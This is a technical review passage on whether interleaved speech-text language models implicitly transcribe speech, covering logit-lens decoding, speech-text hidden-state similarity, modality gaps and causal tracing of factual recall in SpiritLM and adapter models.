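It is also possible that the hidden states of Llama-5/6 still encode the words in a form that the output matrix doesn't decode. The researchers used only the logit lens for the sweep because it takes less compute and because all three decoding methods had shown similar patterns on SIMS-Llama, SIMS-Qwen and Llama-2/3. But transcription is clearly present in all of those models, so the methods might not agree on a model where the logit lens recovers almost nothing. On SIMS-Qwen, the linear probe already recovers the words far more often than the logit lens does, and Llama-5/6 could be a more extreme case of this.

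The latent lens would be the most useful method to try next, since it bypasses the output matrix. A probe's results would be harder to interpret, because it might recognise many words from the sounds in the HuBERT codes even in a model that doesn't represent speech as text. Ruling this out would also require probes on the version trained without interleaved data, which Sternberg and colleagues don't report.

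Something may simply have gone wrong in training. Sternberg and colleagues give one result for each mixture and no repeated runs. Maimon, Hassid and colleagues report in *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* that their usual learning rate made longer runs unstable, so they lowered it for those runs. The benchmark results offer some evidence against a failed run. Sternberg and colleagues tested all their models on standard speech benchmarks and write that they performed as expected, with the randomly initialized and non-interleaved versions below the interleaved ones. They mention no exception for Llama-5/6. If their statement covers Llama-5/6, the model processes speech reasonably well even though the logit lens can barely decode any words from it. A failed run would then be unlikely, and a model could do well on these benchmarks without transcription that the logit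 lens can detect.

About 60% of GLM-4-Voice's pre-training tokens came from interleaved sequences, which is between the two fractions at which decoding worked in these small runs. But GLM-4-Voice was trained on several hundred times as many tokens and uses a different speech tokenizer, so any threshold in the small runs may be at a different fraction for it.

### Why the runs don't rank one third against two thirds

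SIMS-Llama scores higher than Llama-2/3 with the logit lens but slightly lower with the latent lens. The two models come from different training runs as well as different mixtures, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the interleaved fraction. Llama-1/3 has the same mixture as SIMS-Llama but scores 48.8% with the logit lens, almost the same as Llama-2/3, so the logit-lens difference appears even when the interleaved fraction doesn't change. These results therefore don't establish that a higher interleaved fraction brings speech closer to the model's text hidden states and moves it away from the output matrix.

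SIMS-Llama may simply have trained for longer. Maimon and colleagues estimate training compute with the usual approximation

C ≈ 6 N D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They list SIMS-Llama at 3.2 billion parameters and 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, which gives about 3.1 billion tokens. The batch size that Sternberg and colleagues state for their own runs gives 1.3 billion over the same number of steps. They describe their setup as matching the original and report comparable benchmark scores for the two models, so the stated batch size might refer to only part of the full batch. If the figures are right, however, SIMS-Llama saw more than twice as much data, and that could account for its higher recall.

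Among the runs that share a setup, Llama-1/3 ranks the correct token first more often than Llama-2/3 (32.7% vs. 27.3%), but Llama-2/3 ranks it in the top thirty more often (65.0% vs. 61.6%). These gaps are small compared with the 13-point gap between SIMS-Llama and Llama-1/3, which have the same mixture. The paper reports latent lens results only for Llama-2/3 and the two SIMS models. Results for Llama-1/3 would show whether the interleaved fraction affects the similarity between speech and text hidden states.

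### What the interleaved fraction leaves unchanged

The interleaved fraction is the share of training tokens that come from mixed sequences. Raising it from 1/3 to 2/3 doubles the amount of mixed material without changing how each sequence is composed. That composition depends on the share of words that appear as speech, which is 0.3 in all of these runs, and on the length of the spoken spans, which the researchers draw from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10 words. A 100-word passage therefore contains about three spoken spans.

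Both settings could well affect decoding, because each switch from speech back to text encourages the model to represent speech in a way that also works for text. If the spans averaged three words, the same passage would contain about ten of these switches. With longer spans, the model would more often predict speech from speech and would have fewer chances to connect speech with text.

Sternberg and colleagues don't vary either setting, and Maimon and colleagues use the same two values. Nguyen and colleagues tried different span lengths in early experiments with SpiritLM and found little effect on their benchmarks, but they give no figures and didn't decode hidden states. They also found that accuracy on the spoken story test rose steadily as they used more of their 8.4 billion tokens of aligned speech and text, from none to all of it. Even with all of it, interleaved sequences made up only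 a third of SpiritLM's training, so that experiment doesn't reach the high fractions at which decoding collapsed in Llama-5/6.

### Decodable words and spoken factual knowledge

If implicit transcription lets a model apply what it learned from text, models that transcribe better should also do better on tests of factual knowledge when the input is speech. To test this, Sternberg and colleagues completed each factual prompt once with the right answer and once with a wrong one from the same category, as in "The color of a banana is yellow" and "The color of a banana is red". A model scored a point when it gave the true spoken sentence a higher probability than the false one, so guessing would give 50%.

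They then compared accuracy with logit-lens recall across the official SIMS models and their own variants. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was 0.70 for the current word (p = 0.005) and 0.65 for the next word (p = 0.012). These p-values correspond to a sample of 14 models, which is so small that a rough 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.9.

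The correlation may also come mostly from the difference between models that transcribe and models that don't. Five of the variants have a top-ten recall below 6%. If these five also had the lowest factual accuracy, and recall and accuracy were unrelated within the five and within the other nine, the expected rank correlation across all 14 would still be 0.69. A value of 0.70 is therefore compatible with no relation among the models with clear transcription.

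Besides longer training, the starting weights are an obvious common cause. A randomly initialized model lacks both the facts that a text model has already learned and the written words that the logit lens looks for. Sternberg and colleagues describe the result as an association and note that their randomly initialized models have some measurable recall despite low accuracy. One way to control for such causes would be to train several models on the same mixture with different random seeds and check whether those with higher recall also know more, although this would still be a correlation.

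### When interleaving improves speech performance

Maimon and colleagues trained several dozen models to study how interleaved speech models improve with size and data. They kept pure speech, pure text and interleaved data in roughly equal parts, so their results can show whether interleaving helps, but not how much interleaved data to use. The interleaved model that started from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 overtook a speech-only model on spoken story tests after about 5,000 steps, or 720 million tokens, and its lead tended to grow with further training.

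The benefit of interleaving depends on the text model. With OPT-125M, a smaller and weaker model, interleaving did worse than speech alone at every training length except the longest, where the two were about equal. On a test of grammar, even the Qwen model did better without interleaving. Maimon and colleagues suggest this is partly because an interleaved model trains on fewer speech tokens per step. These results make sense if interleaving mainly gives the model access to knowledge from text, since a weak text model has less of that knowledge and judging spoken grammar may depend more on practice with speech. The sweep on Llama 3.2 might therefore have turned out differently with a weaker starting model.

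Maimon and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. At 2 × 10²⁰ operations, their best model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 4.2 billion tokens. Cuervo and Marxer's earlier analysis of speech-only models implies 463 million parameters and 72 billion tokens for the same budget. Interleaved models seem to gain more from a larger text model than from more data. This is a drawback for interpretability because the SIMS models have trained on comparatively little speech and have probably stayed closer to their original text models than SpiritLM or GLM-4-Voice have to theirs, so their hidden states may look more like text.

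The cross-modal scores in the scaling paper also help interpret the logit-lens results. On the easier story test, recorded in several voices, SIMS-Llama and the Qwen model of about the same size are nearly equal when everything is spoken (86.2% and 85.4%). When the beginning is spoken and the endings are written, SIMS-Llama scores 90.4% and the Qwen model 75.2%. A model scores written endings with the text-token part of the output matrix, which the logit lens also uses to decode words, so SIMS-Qwen's low logit-lens recall may reflect a real difficulty in continuing speech as text. But the Qwen model also does worse when everything is written (88.9%, compared with 96.3% for SIMS-Llama), so some of the gap comes from weaker performance on text.

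### The cost in acoustic detail

Interleaving may work against one purpose of speech tokens, which is to keep the voice and mood that a transcript loses. *Optimizing Speech Language Models for Acoustic Consistency* (2025) compares a speech-only model with an interleaved one, both built on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 architecture. The speech tokens come from WavTokenizer, a tokenizer with 4,096 codes designed to reconstruct the original sound, so they retain more acoustic detail than HuBERT codes. The consistency tests check whether a model gives a higher probability to a natural recording than to one in which, for example, the speaker changes halfway through. The alignment tests check whether it gives a higher probability to a recording whose mood or background fits the words than to one where it doesn't. Random guessing would score 50% on both kinds of test.

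| Test | Speech only | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent speaker | 90.0 | 83.5 |
| Consistent gender of voice | 90.0 | 83.5 |
| Consistent sentiment | 81.8 | 73.0 |
| Consistent room acoustics | 91.0 | 84.5 |
| Consistent background, domain version | 78.0 | 75.0 |
| Consistent background, random version | 68.5 | 71.5 |
| Sentiment fits the words | 48.5 | 54.5 |
| Background fits the words | 51.5 | 58.0 |
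| Real words over invented ones | 67.0 | 73.7 |
| Grammatical over ungrammatical sentences | 57.2 | 58.3 |

Interleaving improves the recognition of real words by nearly seven points but lowers consistency for speaker, gender, sentiment and room by six to nine. The paper's text describes a loss of 5 to 9 points on every acoustic factor, but its results show one background score falling by only 3 points and the other rising by 3. The two models share a tokenizer and an architecture, so the training data is the likely cause of the differences. Interleaving may lead the model to represent words at the expense of sound, or the model may have been trained on less speech, because text replaces 35 to 55% of each interleaved utterance.

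Sternberg and colleagues leave open whether implicit transcription harms acoustic abilities, and the acoustic study doesn't decode words from its models. Measuring both acoustic consistency and word decoding in one set of models, trained on different shares of interleaved data, would show whether consistency falls as words become easier to decode. The Llama runs are poorly suited to this because HuBERT codes discard much of the speaker's voice before the language model receives them, so the experiment would need a tokenizer like WavTokenizer.

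## Whether the same words have similar hidden states in text and in speech

A decoding method can recover a word from a hidden state even if most of that state represents something else, such as the sounds still to come. Recovering a spoken word this way therefore does not show that its whole hidden state resembles the one for the written word. This resemblance matters for probes and steering vectors, which rely on directions in hidden states. A direction found at text positions is more likely to work at speech positions if the hidden states at both are similar.

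### Matching a short sequence to a long one

Because speech takes up more positions than text, the hidden states of a spoken and a written sentence don't pair up by themselves. The simplest solution is to average them. With T_s speech positions and T_t text positions, mean pooling gives one vector per version at each layer ℓ:

h̄_speech = (1/T_s) Σ_i h_speech(i, ℓ) and h̄_text = (1/T_t) Σ_j h_text(j, ℓ).

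Averaging loses most of the information about which word is where, so two different sentences on one topic can have similar averages.

Time alignment keeps each word's hidden states separate when comparing speech with text. Dynamic time warping computes the similarity of every speech position to every text position, then finds the best path from the first pair to the last that never moves backward in either sequence. This path matches each text token with one or more speech positions. The method works well if the words come in the same order in both versions, as they do when someone reads a text aloud.

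One can also compare each written word's hidden state with the most similar hidden state among the speech positions. But the highest of many similarities tends to be high even when they are random, so this method needs a control with the same number of positions.

### Cosine similarity, distance and CKA

Cosine similarity, which the latent lens also uses, depends only on the directions of two vectors. Euclidean distance depends on their lengths as well:

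d(x, y) = ‖x − y‖.

The vectors x = (3, 4) and y = (6, 8) point in the same direction and have lengths of 5 and 10, so their cosine similarity is 1 and the distance between them is 5. The vector z = (4, 3) is only about 1.4 away from x, but its cosine similarity with x is 0.96. The better match for x is therefore z by distance but y by cosine similarity.

The two measures are connected by

d(x, y)² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 ‖x‖ ‖y‖ cos(x, y).

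In a transformer, the Euclidean distance between a speech vector and a text vector can grow with depth even as their directions become more similar, because hidden states usually get longer as each layer adds to them. For example, if both vectors have length 5 and a cosine similarity of 0.5 in an early layer, and both have length 40 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 in a late one, the distance between them grows from 5 to about 18.

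Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of vectors. Let the rows of X be the hidden states at N speech positions and the rows of Y those at the N matching text positions. The matrix K = XXᵀ then contains the dot product of every pair of speech positions, and L = YYᵀ does the same for text. CKA measures how well these two patterns agree:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨HKH, HLH⟩_F / ( ‖HKH‖_F ‖HLH‖_F ).

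H is the centering matrix, which subtracts each set's average vector from every vector in that set. ⟨A, B⟩_F is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in A and B, and ‖A‖_F is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩_F. A value of 1 means the two patterns are the same up to scale.

CKA never compares a speech vector with a text vector directly. If two spoken words have the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and their written forms have (0, 1) and (0, −1), the CKA is 1, but the cosine between each spoken word and its written form is 0. A probe trained on the text vectors would fail on the speech vectors, and the latent lens could fail too. High CKA is therefore weaker evidence than high cosine similarity that text-based tools will work on speech.

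### SpiritLM with and without interleaved data

Nguyen and colleagues gave SpiritLM the same sentences as text and as speech codes. For each word, they took the highest similarity between the hidden states at its speech positions and those at its text positions, and they averaged this over a test set. The similarity rises from layer 2 to layer 20 of the model's 32 layers. The version trained on text and speech in separate sequences does not show this pattern. A model trained on alternating written and spoken copies of each word shows some similarity, but less than SpiritLM, especially in the early and middle layers.

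Taking the highest value inflates the similarity equally in all of these models, because they process the same words as the same codes. The difference between them must therefore come from training. This difference matches the logit-lens results from the Llama 3.2 training runs with and without interleaved data, so two different methods point to the same effect of interleaving in models that started from different text models.

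The result for paired copies may be weaker because a model trained on each word in both forms, one right after the other, can learn to convert between them locally. SpiritLM's training data has no such copies, so training may push it more strongly to represent a spoken word as it would the written one.

The layer-by-layer curves don't include a comparison with mismatched words, so they could partly reflect speech hidden states moving closer to text hidden states in general. However, Nguyen and colleagues also compared every speech position with every text position in a single sentence. In the middle layers, the similarity was high toward the end of each word, when the model has received most of the word's sounds. In SIMS-Llama, too, the logit lens recovers more words at their last speech position than at their first.

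### Does similarity predict better answers?

Researchers call the difference between a model's scores on written and spoken versions of the same questions the modality gap:

gap = score with text input − score with speech input.

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, measured the modality gap in adapter models. They connected the Whisper encoder to four text models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and trained each on about 637,000 dialogues with synthetic speech. They trained each model once by updating all its weights and once with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. On VoiceBench, a benchmark for voice assistants, the trained models scored about 25 points lower with speech than the original text models did with text. Training had lowered their scores by about 9 points even on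 written questions, and the modality gap accounted for the other 16.

With mean pooling, both the cosine similarity and the Euclidean distance between speech and text increased with depth in every model. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the two forms converge in direction while diverging in magnitude. The growing distance doesn't establish that the magnitudes diverge, since it would also occur if speech and text vectors got longer at the same rate. Testing this would require comparing the lengths directly.

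Among the LoRA models, checkpoints with higher cosine similarity had smaller gaps (R² = 0.75). A token-level score, which averages each text token's similarity to its best-matching speech position, correlated slightly more strongly with the gap (R² = 0.81). When the researchers updated all weights, the relationship was much weaker (R² = 0.39 for the pooled cosine). But many of the data points are successive checkpoints of the same model, and both similarity and speech performance improve during training. For example, the smallest LoRA model's gap fell from 33.5 to 15.6 points between steps 2,000 and 10,000. Anything else that changed steadily during training would also correlate with the gap.

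Xiang and colleagues therefore edited the speech vectors. One edit rotated each speech vector toward the matching text vector, and another rescaled it to the text vector's length. They applied each edit either to the three worst-aligned speech positions or to every matched position. The table shows percent accuracy on one VoiceBench subset.

| Model and training | Text | Speech, unedited | Direction, worst three | Direction, all | Length, worst three | Length, all |
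|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 43.6 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 38.7 | 37.3 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 47.9 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 38.9 | 38.2 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 41.1 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 53.2 | 45.8 | 49.2 | 47.7 | 42.9 | 40.0 |

Matching the direction helped in five of eight cases, changed nothing in one and hurt in two. Matching the length helped in only one. Some gains are small. The published percentages are all consistent with a test of 553 questions, so the improvement from 38.9% to 40.5% would be nine more correct answers.

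The direction edit also gives the model new information, because it requires the written question and points the speech vector in the same direction as the correct written word's vector. In one example, the model had mistaken "Brittany" for "Britain", and the edits corrected the answer. This shows that the model can use a text-like direction at a speech position, which is encouraging for steering with text vectors. It doesn't show that poor alignment caused the original mistake, because the model may simply have misrecognized the spoken name.

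### The semantic hub hypothesis

If a model represents the same content alike in text and speech, this could be part of a more general pattern. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that language models map inputs of different kinds, such as two languages or an image and its caption, into a shared space in their middle layers. Because it is hard to say what counts as a high similarity in thousands of dimensions, they state the claim in relative terms. If a and b have the same meaning in different forms, and u is an unrelated input in the same form as b, then

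sim(M(a), M(b)) > sim(M(a), M(u)),

where M gives the model's hidden state. A second part of the hypothesis is that the model's dominant language anchors this space. When Llama 3 reads Chinese, for instance, the logit lens favors the English translation of the next word over the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31.

The evidence on audio is limited. Wu and colleagues used SALMONN, an adapter model, and 1,000 ten-second recordings with labels such as "duck quacking" or "playing cello". In the intermediate layers, a recording's hidden states were more similar to those of its own label than to those of other labels. The researchers could also use English words to steer whether SALMONN classified a sound as coming from a mammal or another animal, so the shared representation affects its answers. These results make a shared space for spoken and written words plausible but don't test it,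 because recognising a duck is different from recognising the spoken word "duck", and a label is far shorter than a sentence.

Wu and colleagues didn't test the second part of the hypothesis on audio, because SALMONN's vocabulary has no audio tokens to compare with the text tokens. Models with discrete speech tokens allow this test. When text tokens get most of the logit-lens probability in SIMS-Llama's middle layers during speech, the result is close to what the hypothesis predicts, with text as the dominant language.

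### Similar questions, different answers

In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can represent the same question similarly in speech and in text and still answer differently. They studied four released adapter models on SpeechMMLU, a spoken version of MMLU, and on four kinds of reasoning puzzle from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). They matched speech positions to text tokens with dynamic time warping, averaged the hidden states at the speech positions matched to each token, and computed CKA for every pair of layers.

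| Model | CKA between speech and text | Gap on SpeechMMLU, points | Gap on BBH, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | clearly higher in middle layers | 3.3 | 12.8 |
| MiniCPM-o | clearly higher in middle layers | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA-Omni | high between most layers | about 58.8 | about 12.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | low until the last speech layers | 43.1 | 2.2 |

CKA predicts the size of the gap between text and speech poorly here. LLaMA-Omni has high similarity nearly everywhere but the largest gap, although many of its answers to spoken questions were in an unusable format. Qwen2-Audio's small gap on BBH is not very informative, because its internal preferences stay near chance for both kinds of input.

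Hsu and colleagues still found the middle-layer similarity in Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o when they used a single speech position per text token, and it was higher than in a control with shuffled text positions. They also took one hidden state from the end of each of 100 questions and compared the spoken set with the written set. In two of the four combinations of model and benchmark, however, CKA rose about as much when they paired each question with a different one from the same category. Some of the similarity may therefore reflect the type of question rather than its exact content.

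To follow how an answer forms, Hsu and colleagues used the logit lens at the last position of the prompt. They computed the margin

m(ℓ) = q(correct answer, ℓ) − q(strongest wrong answer, ℓ),

where q is the probability among the possible answers only. In Qwen2.5-Omni, 233 of the 1,000 BBH puzzles had a correct answer only with text input. For these, the margin in layers 23 to 28 was on average 0.135 higher with text than with speech. For the 107 puzzles with a correct answer only from speech, it was 0.230 lower with text.

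Since the groups are based on which answer was correct, some difference in the final margins is almost guaranteed. It is more informative that the difference appears late, after the layers in which the question's words look most alike. But CKA compares the words of the question, while the margin comes from the end of the prompt, where the model has to bring those words together, so the hidden states that align in the middle layers are not the same ones that differ later. An error could arise when attention carries information from the question to the end of the prompt, or from a single misrepresented word that barely affects the average CKA. Most of the BBH gap comes from puzzles about who is lying, where speech input lowers accuracy from 89.6% to 52.0%. A speech recogniser also made the most errors on these puzzles, so misheard names could be part of the problem.

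### Editing attention and rescaling speech

At the end of the prompt, Qwen2.5-Omni spreads its attention more widely over a spoken question than over a written one. In layers 23 to 28, it typically takes 3.7 times as many positions to account for 90% of the attention. Hsu and colleagues tested whether this matters by concentrating the attention without changing the input. If p_j is the share of a head's attention within the speech that goes to position j, they replaced it with

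p′_j = p_j^(1/τ) / Σ_k p_k^(1/τ), with τ = 0.6,

which makes large shares larger and small ones smaller. They kept the head's total attention to the speech constant. The model had to answer with the code X or Y, and the researchers varied which code stood for which answer and the order of the instructions.

In all four versions, the edit increased the difference between the scores of X and Y by 0.008 to 0.033. Sharpening attention in middle layers had a clear positive effect in only one version, and moving the sharpened attention to random positions within the speech had none. So late attention affects how strongly the model prefers one code to the other, but the effect is tiny, since a 0.033 change in the score difference shifts the probability of a two-way choice by less than one percentage point. It also isn't an effect on accuracy. The model's choice often changed when the codes swapped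 meanings, and Hsu and colleagues claim a causal effect only on the separation of the codes.

They report a further experiment as exploratory. They shifted and scaled Qwen2.5-Omni's speech hidden states so that their means and standard deviations matched those of text:

h′ = μ_text + σ_text (h − μ_speech) / σ_speech.

At the input layer, this lowered accuracy on BBH from 62.3% to 46.8%, which is no better than guessing, since these puzzles all have two possible answers. At the last layer, accuracy was 61.2%, but an edit to speech positions that late can hardly affect the answer, which the model produces at a later position.

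The drop is strong evidence that the statistical difference between speech and text is not just removable noise. The model learned to process speech vectors with their own mean and scale, and its first layers may depend on both. Most of Xiang and colleagues' length edits also did harm. Neither result rules out interchangeable speech and text hidden states in the middle layers, because Hsu and colleagues report this rescaling only for the input and the last layer.

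### Which results might differ with discrete speech tokens

All of Hsu and colleagues' results come from adapter models, so applying them to SpiritLM, GLM-4-Voice or the SIMS models requires inference. The general argument should still hold, because similar hidden states don't guarantee similar answers in any architecture, but several of the specific findings could differ.

The similarity between hidden states for spoken and written words is most likely to differ from that in adapter models in the late layers. A model such as SpiritLM has to predict speech codes at speech positions, so these hidden states should become less similar near the output even when the model captures the meaning of both equally well. A late drop in similarity would therefore be a much less useful sign of poor speech understanding than it is in an adapter model.

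How a researcher can measure the answer margin depends on whether SpiritLM answers in text or in speech. If the spoken question is followed by the marker for text, the researcher can measure the margin as Hsu and colleagues did. If the model answers in speech, several answers may start with the same speech code, so the margin would have to cover a whole series of codes.

Attention probably depends more on the number of speech positions than on whether they are discrete. GLM-4-Voice uses 12.5 tokens a second, close to the 10 vectors a second in Xiang and colleagues' adapter models, while SpiritLM uses up to 25, so attention should be more spread out in SpiritLM. But shortening the input might not fix the errors. When Hsu and colleagues sped up the recordings for Qwen2.5-Omni by a factor of 1.2, the model correctly answered 113 of the 233 questions it had previously got right only from text,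 but it also made new mistakes. The net gain of 2.2 points was within the margin of error.

The effect of rescaling is the hardest to predict. SpiritLM's speech embeddings started from random values, and nothing in training required them to have the same mean or scale as text embeddings. Rescaling them at the input could be as harmful as in Qwen2.5-Omni. A more useful experiment would replace the hidden states of a spoken word with those of its written form in a middle layer, where SpiritLM's similarity is high, and check whether the answer stays the same. Causal tracing in SpiritLM is a more direct test of shared function than similarity measures, which can't establish it alone.

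## Tracing which hidden states cause a factual answer

Causal tracing overwrites a hidden state and measures how the answer changes, to test whether the model uses that state. Meng and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 to locate facts in text models, and traced much of the factual knowledge to the feed-forward steps of the middle layers. Modica and colleagues applied it to SpiritLM to find out whether the model retrieves facts the same way for spoken prompts as for written ones.

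### Three runs on one prompt

In the prompt "The capital of Italy is", the subject of the fact is "Italy" and the correct answer is "Rome". Causal tracing runs the model on this prompt three times.

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the researcher saves every hidden state along with the probability of "Rome". In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embedding of "Italy", so the model can no longer identify the country and the probability of "Rome" falls. The restoration run has the same noise, but the researcher overwrites one hidden state with its saved clean value and lets the later layers continue from there. The indirect effect of that hidden state is the probability it brings back:

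IE = P(Rome | noise, one state restored) − P(Rome | noise).

Suppose "Rome" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.35 after restoration. The indirect effect is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. Researchers average this effect over many prompts. They can also restore only the output of an attention step or a feed-forward step.

Some results follow from the architecture. The words before "Italy" receive no information from it, so their hidden states are the same in all three runs and restoring them has no effect. Restoring the last position after the last layer always recovers the full clean probability, because the model computes its answer from that state alone. If "Italy" is a single token, restoring its embedding removes all of the noise. The informative results are how deep in the network restoring "Italy" still works and how early restoring the last position starts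 to work.

Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, divide the indirect effect by the total loss of probability:

recovery rate = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted).

In the example, the recovery rate is 0.30 / 0.55, or about 55%. It allows comparison across prompts even when the model assigns higher probability to some answers than to others.

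### Written and spoken prompts in SpiritLM

Modica and colleagues used the Known dataset, which contains almost 1,000 factual prompts that the text model GPT-2 XL completes correctly, each with its subject and answer marked. They made spoken versions with the speech synthesizer MeloTTS. SpiritLM answered both written and spoken prompts in text. They kept the prompts it answered correctly, filtering separately for each type of input and accepting close variants such as "the city of Rome". The published traces cover 754 prompts.

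To add noise to a spoken subject, the researchers first had to find it among the speech codes. They used a version of HuBERT trained for speech recognition, which estimates how likely each letter is in each short frame of audio. Since the transcript is known, the task is only to find the most probable way of spreading its letters over the frames. If K(t, j) is the score of the best alignment of the first j letters with the first t frames, then

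K(t+1, j+1) = max { K(t, j) · p(letter j+1 at t+1), K(t, j+1) · p(no change at t+1) }.

Following the best path backwards gives each word a start and end time. If the tokenizer produces r codes a second, the word covers the codes from ⌊start × r⌋ to ⌈end × r⌉. At SpiritLM's 25 codes a second, the word "Italy" spoken between 0.62 and 1.03 seconds would cover codes 15 to 26.

On written prompts, restoration in the base model Llama 2 has strong effects at the subject in the early and middle layers, especially in the feed-forward steps, and at the last position in the upper layers, as in other text models. SpiritLM's traces for written prompts are nearly identical, so its speech training seems to have left factual recall from text intact. On spoken prompts, the effects are much weaker and more diffuse, although the attention and feed-forward steps still have some effect around the subject.

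Modica and colleagues conclude that the mechanism for recalling facts carries over to speech only partially. They can't tell whether the weak effects come from the model, noise in their setup, or the mapping between speech and text tokens. They also suggest that speech and text hidden states may differ in magnitude even where their directions agree.

### Other reasons for a weak speech trace

A spoken name takes up many more positions than a written one. When the researcher restores one of the eleven or so codes for "Italy", the others stay noisy, and later layers receive mostly corrupted information about the country. In text, restoring a one-token subject removes all the noise. Restoring a single position would therefore have a smaller effect in speech even if SpiritLM used the same mechanism for both.

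The measured effect also depends on how researchers combine positions. Modica and colleagues group the speech codes by the text token they belong to, but they don't specify how they combine the effects within a group. Sternberg and colleagues, in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, found that the median spoken word covers six positions, but when the logit lens decodes a word in some layer, it does so at no more than two positions in 82% of cases. If the causal effect is just as concentrated, with 0.3 at two positions and zero at the other four, averaging over the word gives 0.1.

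The size of the effect also depends on the probability the model gives the correct answer before noise is added. If SpiritLM gives "Rome" a probability of only 0.20 after the spoken prompt and 0.05 once noise is added, restoring a hidden state is unlikely to raise the probability by much more than 0.15. The filter keeps correct answers even when their probability is low, and Modica and colleagues report neither the clean probabilities nor a recovery rate. They also give a single count of 754 prompts, although filtering speech and text separately would normally leave fewer prompts for speech. If SpiritLM answers some of the 754 incorrectly when they are spoken, those prompts lower the average effect for speech, because the correct answer had little probability to restore.

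The synthesized speech was not always clear. When Modica and colleagues transcribed the spoken prompts with a small version of Whisper, the word error rate was 19%, or about one error per five-word prompt. They attribute this to the difficulty of transcribing proper nouns, which are often the subjects in this dataset. Filtering should have removed many of the prompts that SpiritLM misrecognized, but some may remain because their answers are easy to guess. A model that failed to recognize "Australia" in "The official language of Australia is" could still answer "English", and restoring the name would then have little effect.

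The noise may also have been added at the wrong positions. The formula for finding a word assumes a constant number of codes per second, but Nguyen and colleagues delete repeated codes before SpiritLM receives them. If a third of the codes were repeats, "Italy" would be at about positions 10 to 17 instead of 15 to 26, and noise at the calculated positions would mostly affect the words after it. Modica and colleagues checked by hand that the audio segments matched the words, but this check would not reveal such a shift. They may well have corrected for the deletions, but their description of the alignment doesn't mention a correction.

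The noise could affect speech differently from text. Meng and colleagues scaled it to the spread of all the input embeddings. In SpiritLM, text tokens far outnumber the 501 added speech codes, so the text embeddings would largely determine this scale. Depending on the size of the speech embeddings, the same noise could be too weak to hide a spoken name or so strong that it disrupts the rest of the prompt.

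The weak speech trace is good evidence that single speech positions affect SpiritLM's answer less than single text positions do. It is much weaker evidence that the model retrieves the fact differently for speech than for text. If anything, the remaining effect around the subject suggests a shared mechanism. The result also comes from one model that answered in text, and a spoken answer might depend on other hidden states.

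### Restoring the whole subject

Most of these explanations make different predictions for an experiment that restores all positions of the subject at once. If S is the set of those positions, the recovery rate at layer ℓ is

R(S, ℓ) = [ P(answer | noise, all states in S restored at ℓ) − P(answer | noise) ] / [ P(answer | clean) − P(answer | noise) ].

R is 1 at the embeddings for both speech and text, because the restoration removes all the noise. It falls in deeper layers as attention carries information about the subject to later positions, where it stays corrupted. The useful comparison is therefore between the speech and text curves.

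| Possible reason for the weak speech trace | Expected result when restoring the whole subject |
|---|---|
| The name is spread over many positions | R falls at about the same layers as for text |
| The model is less sure of answers from speech | Same curve as for text, and single positions also look stronger once normalized |
| The noise hits the wrong positions | The noise barely lowers the probability of the answer |
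| The model mishears many names | The effect becomes stronger after removing the misheard prompts |
| The model retrieves facts from speech differently | R falls at other layers, or other components restore the answer |

A high R in an early layer would not establish a shared mechanism, because the restored states contain all the information the later layers use, however they use it. Restoring only the feed-forward outputs across the whole subject would be a more specific test. If the middle layers look up the fact at the subject tokens in both cases, restoring these outputs should recover a similar share of the answer.

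Text can provide a control for the number of positions. The tokenizer splits some long written names into five or six pieces, and other subjects could be lengthened by spelling them out letter by letter. If single-position effects shrink in the same way for these subjects, length explains at least part of the difference.

Replacing many hidden states at once can have side effects. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of how audio models use intonation and emotion, reports that swapping hidden states at every position changed the output less consistently than swapping only the one at the answer position, and sometimes pushed it in the opposite direction. An experiment on SpiritLM should therefore also restore hidden states at an equal number of positions after the subject, to measure how much of the recovery is specific to the subject's name.

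Chen and colleagues have already restored many positions together, but in adapter models and to study a different question. They replaced the audio with silence and asked the model about the speaker's gender, emotion or language, or about an animal sound. They then restored the hidden states of all written question tokens in one layer. In two Qwen audio models, this had almost no effect in the early layers and a large effect only from about layer 18 on. In two DeSTA models, recovery rose gradually and leveled off after layer 15, and in Voxtral it rose earlier still. The highest recovery from a single position always came from the last token, partly because of the architecture. Since they restored only text positions, these results show at which layers information from the audio reaches the question, not where the model looks up a fact.

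Their method of corruption, which replaces speech with silence, would also need to change for SpiritLM. Silence keeps the number of audio positions constant in an adapter model, but in SpiritLM it may turn into a run of identical codes, most of which the tokenizer deletes. Replacing "Italy" with a recording of another country's name would be safer, provided the researcher matches the positions of the two names.

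### Erasing text information from adapter models

If a speech model answers using an internal transcript, removing that transcript should prevent the answer. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, tested this in two adapter models, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. The hypothesis is that when a transcript contains everything a task requires, a speech model will make the same decisions as a speech recogniser followed by the same text model.

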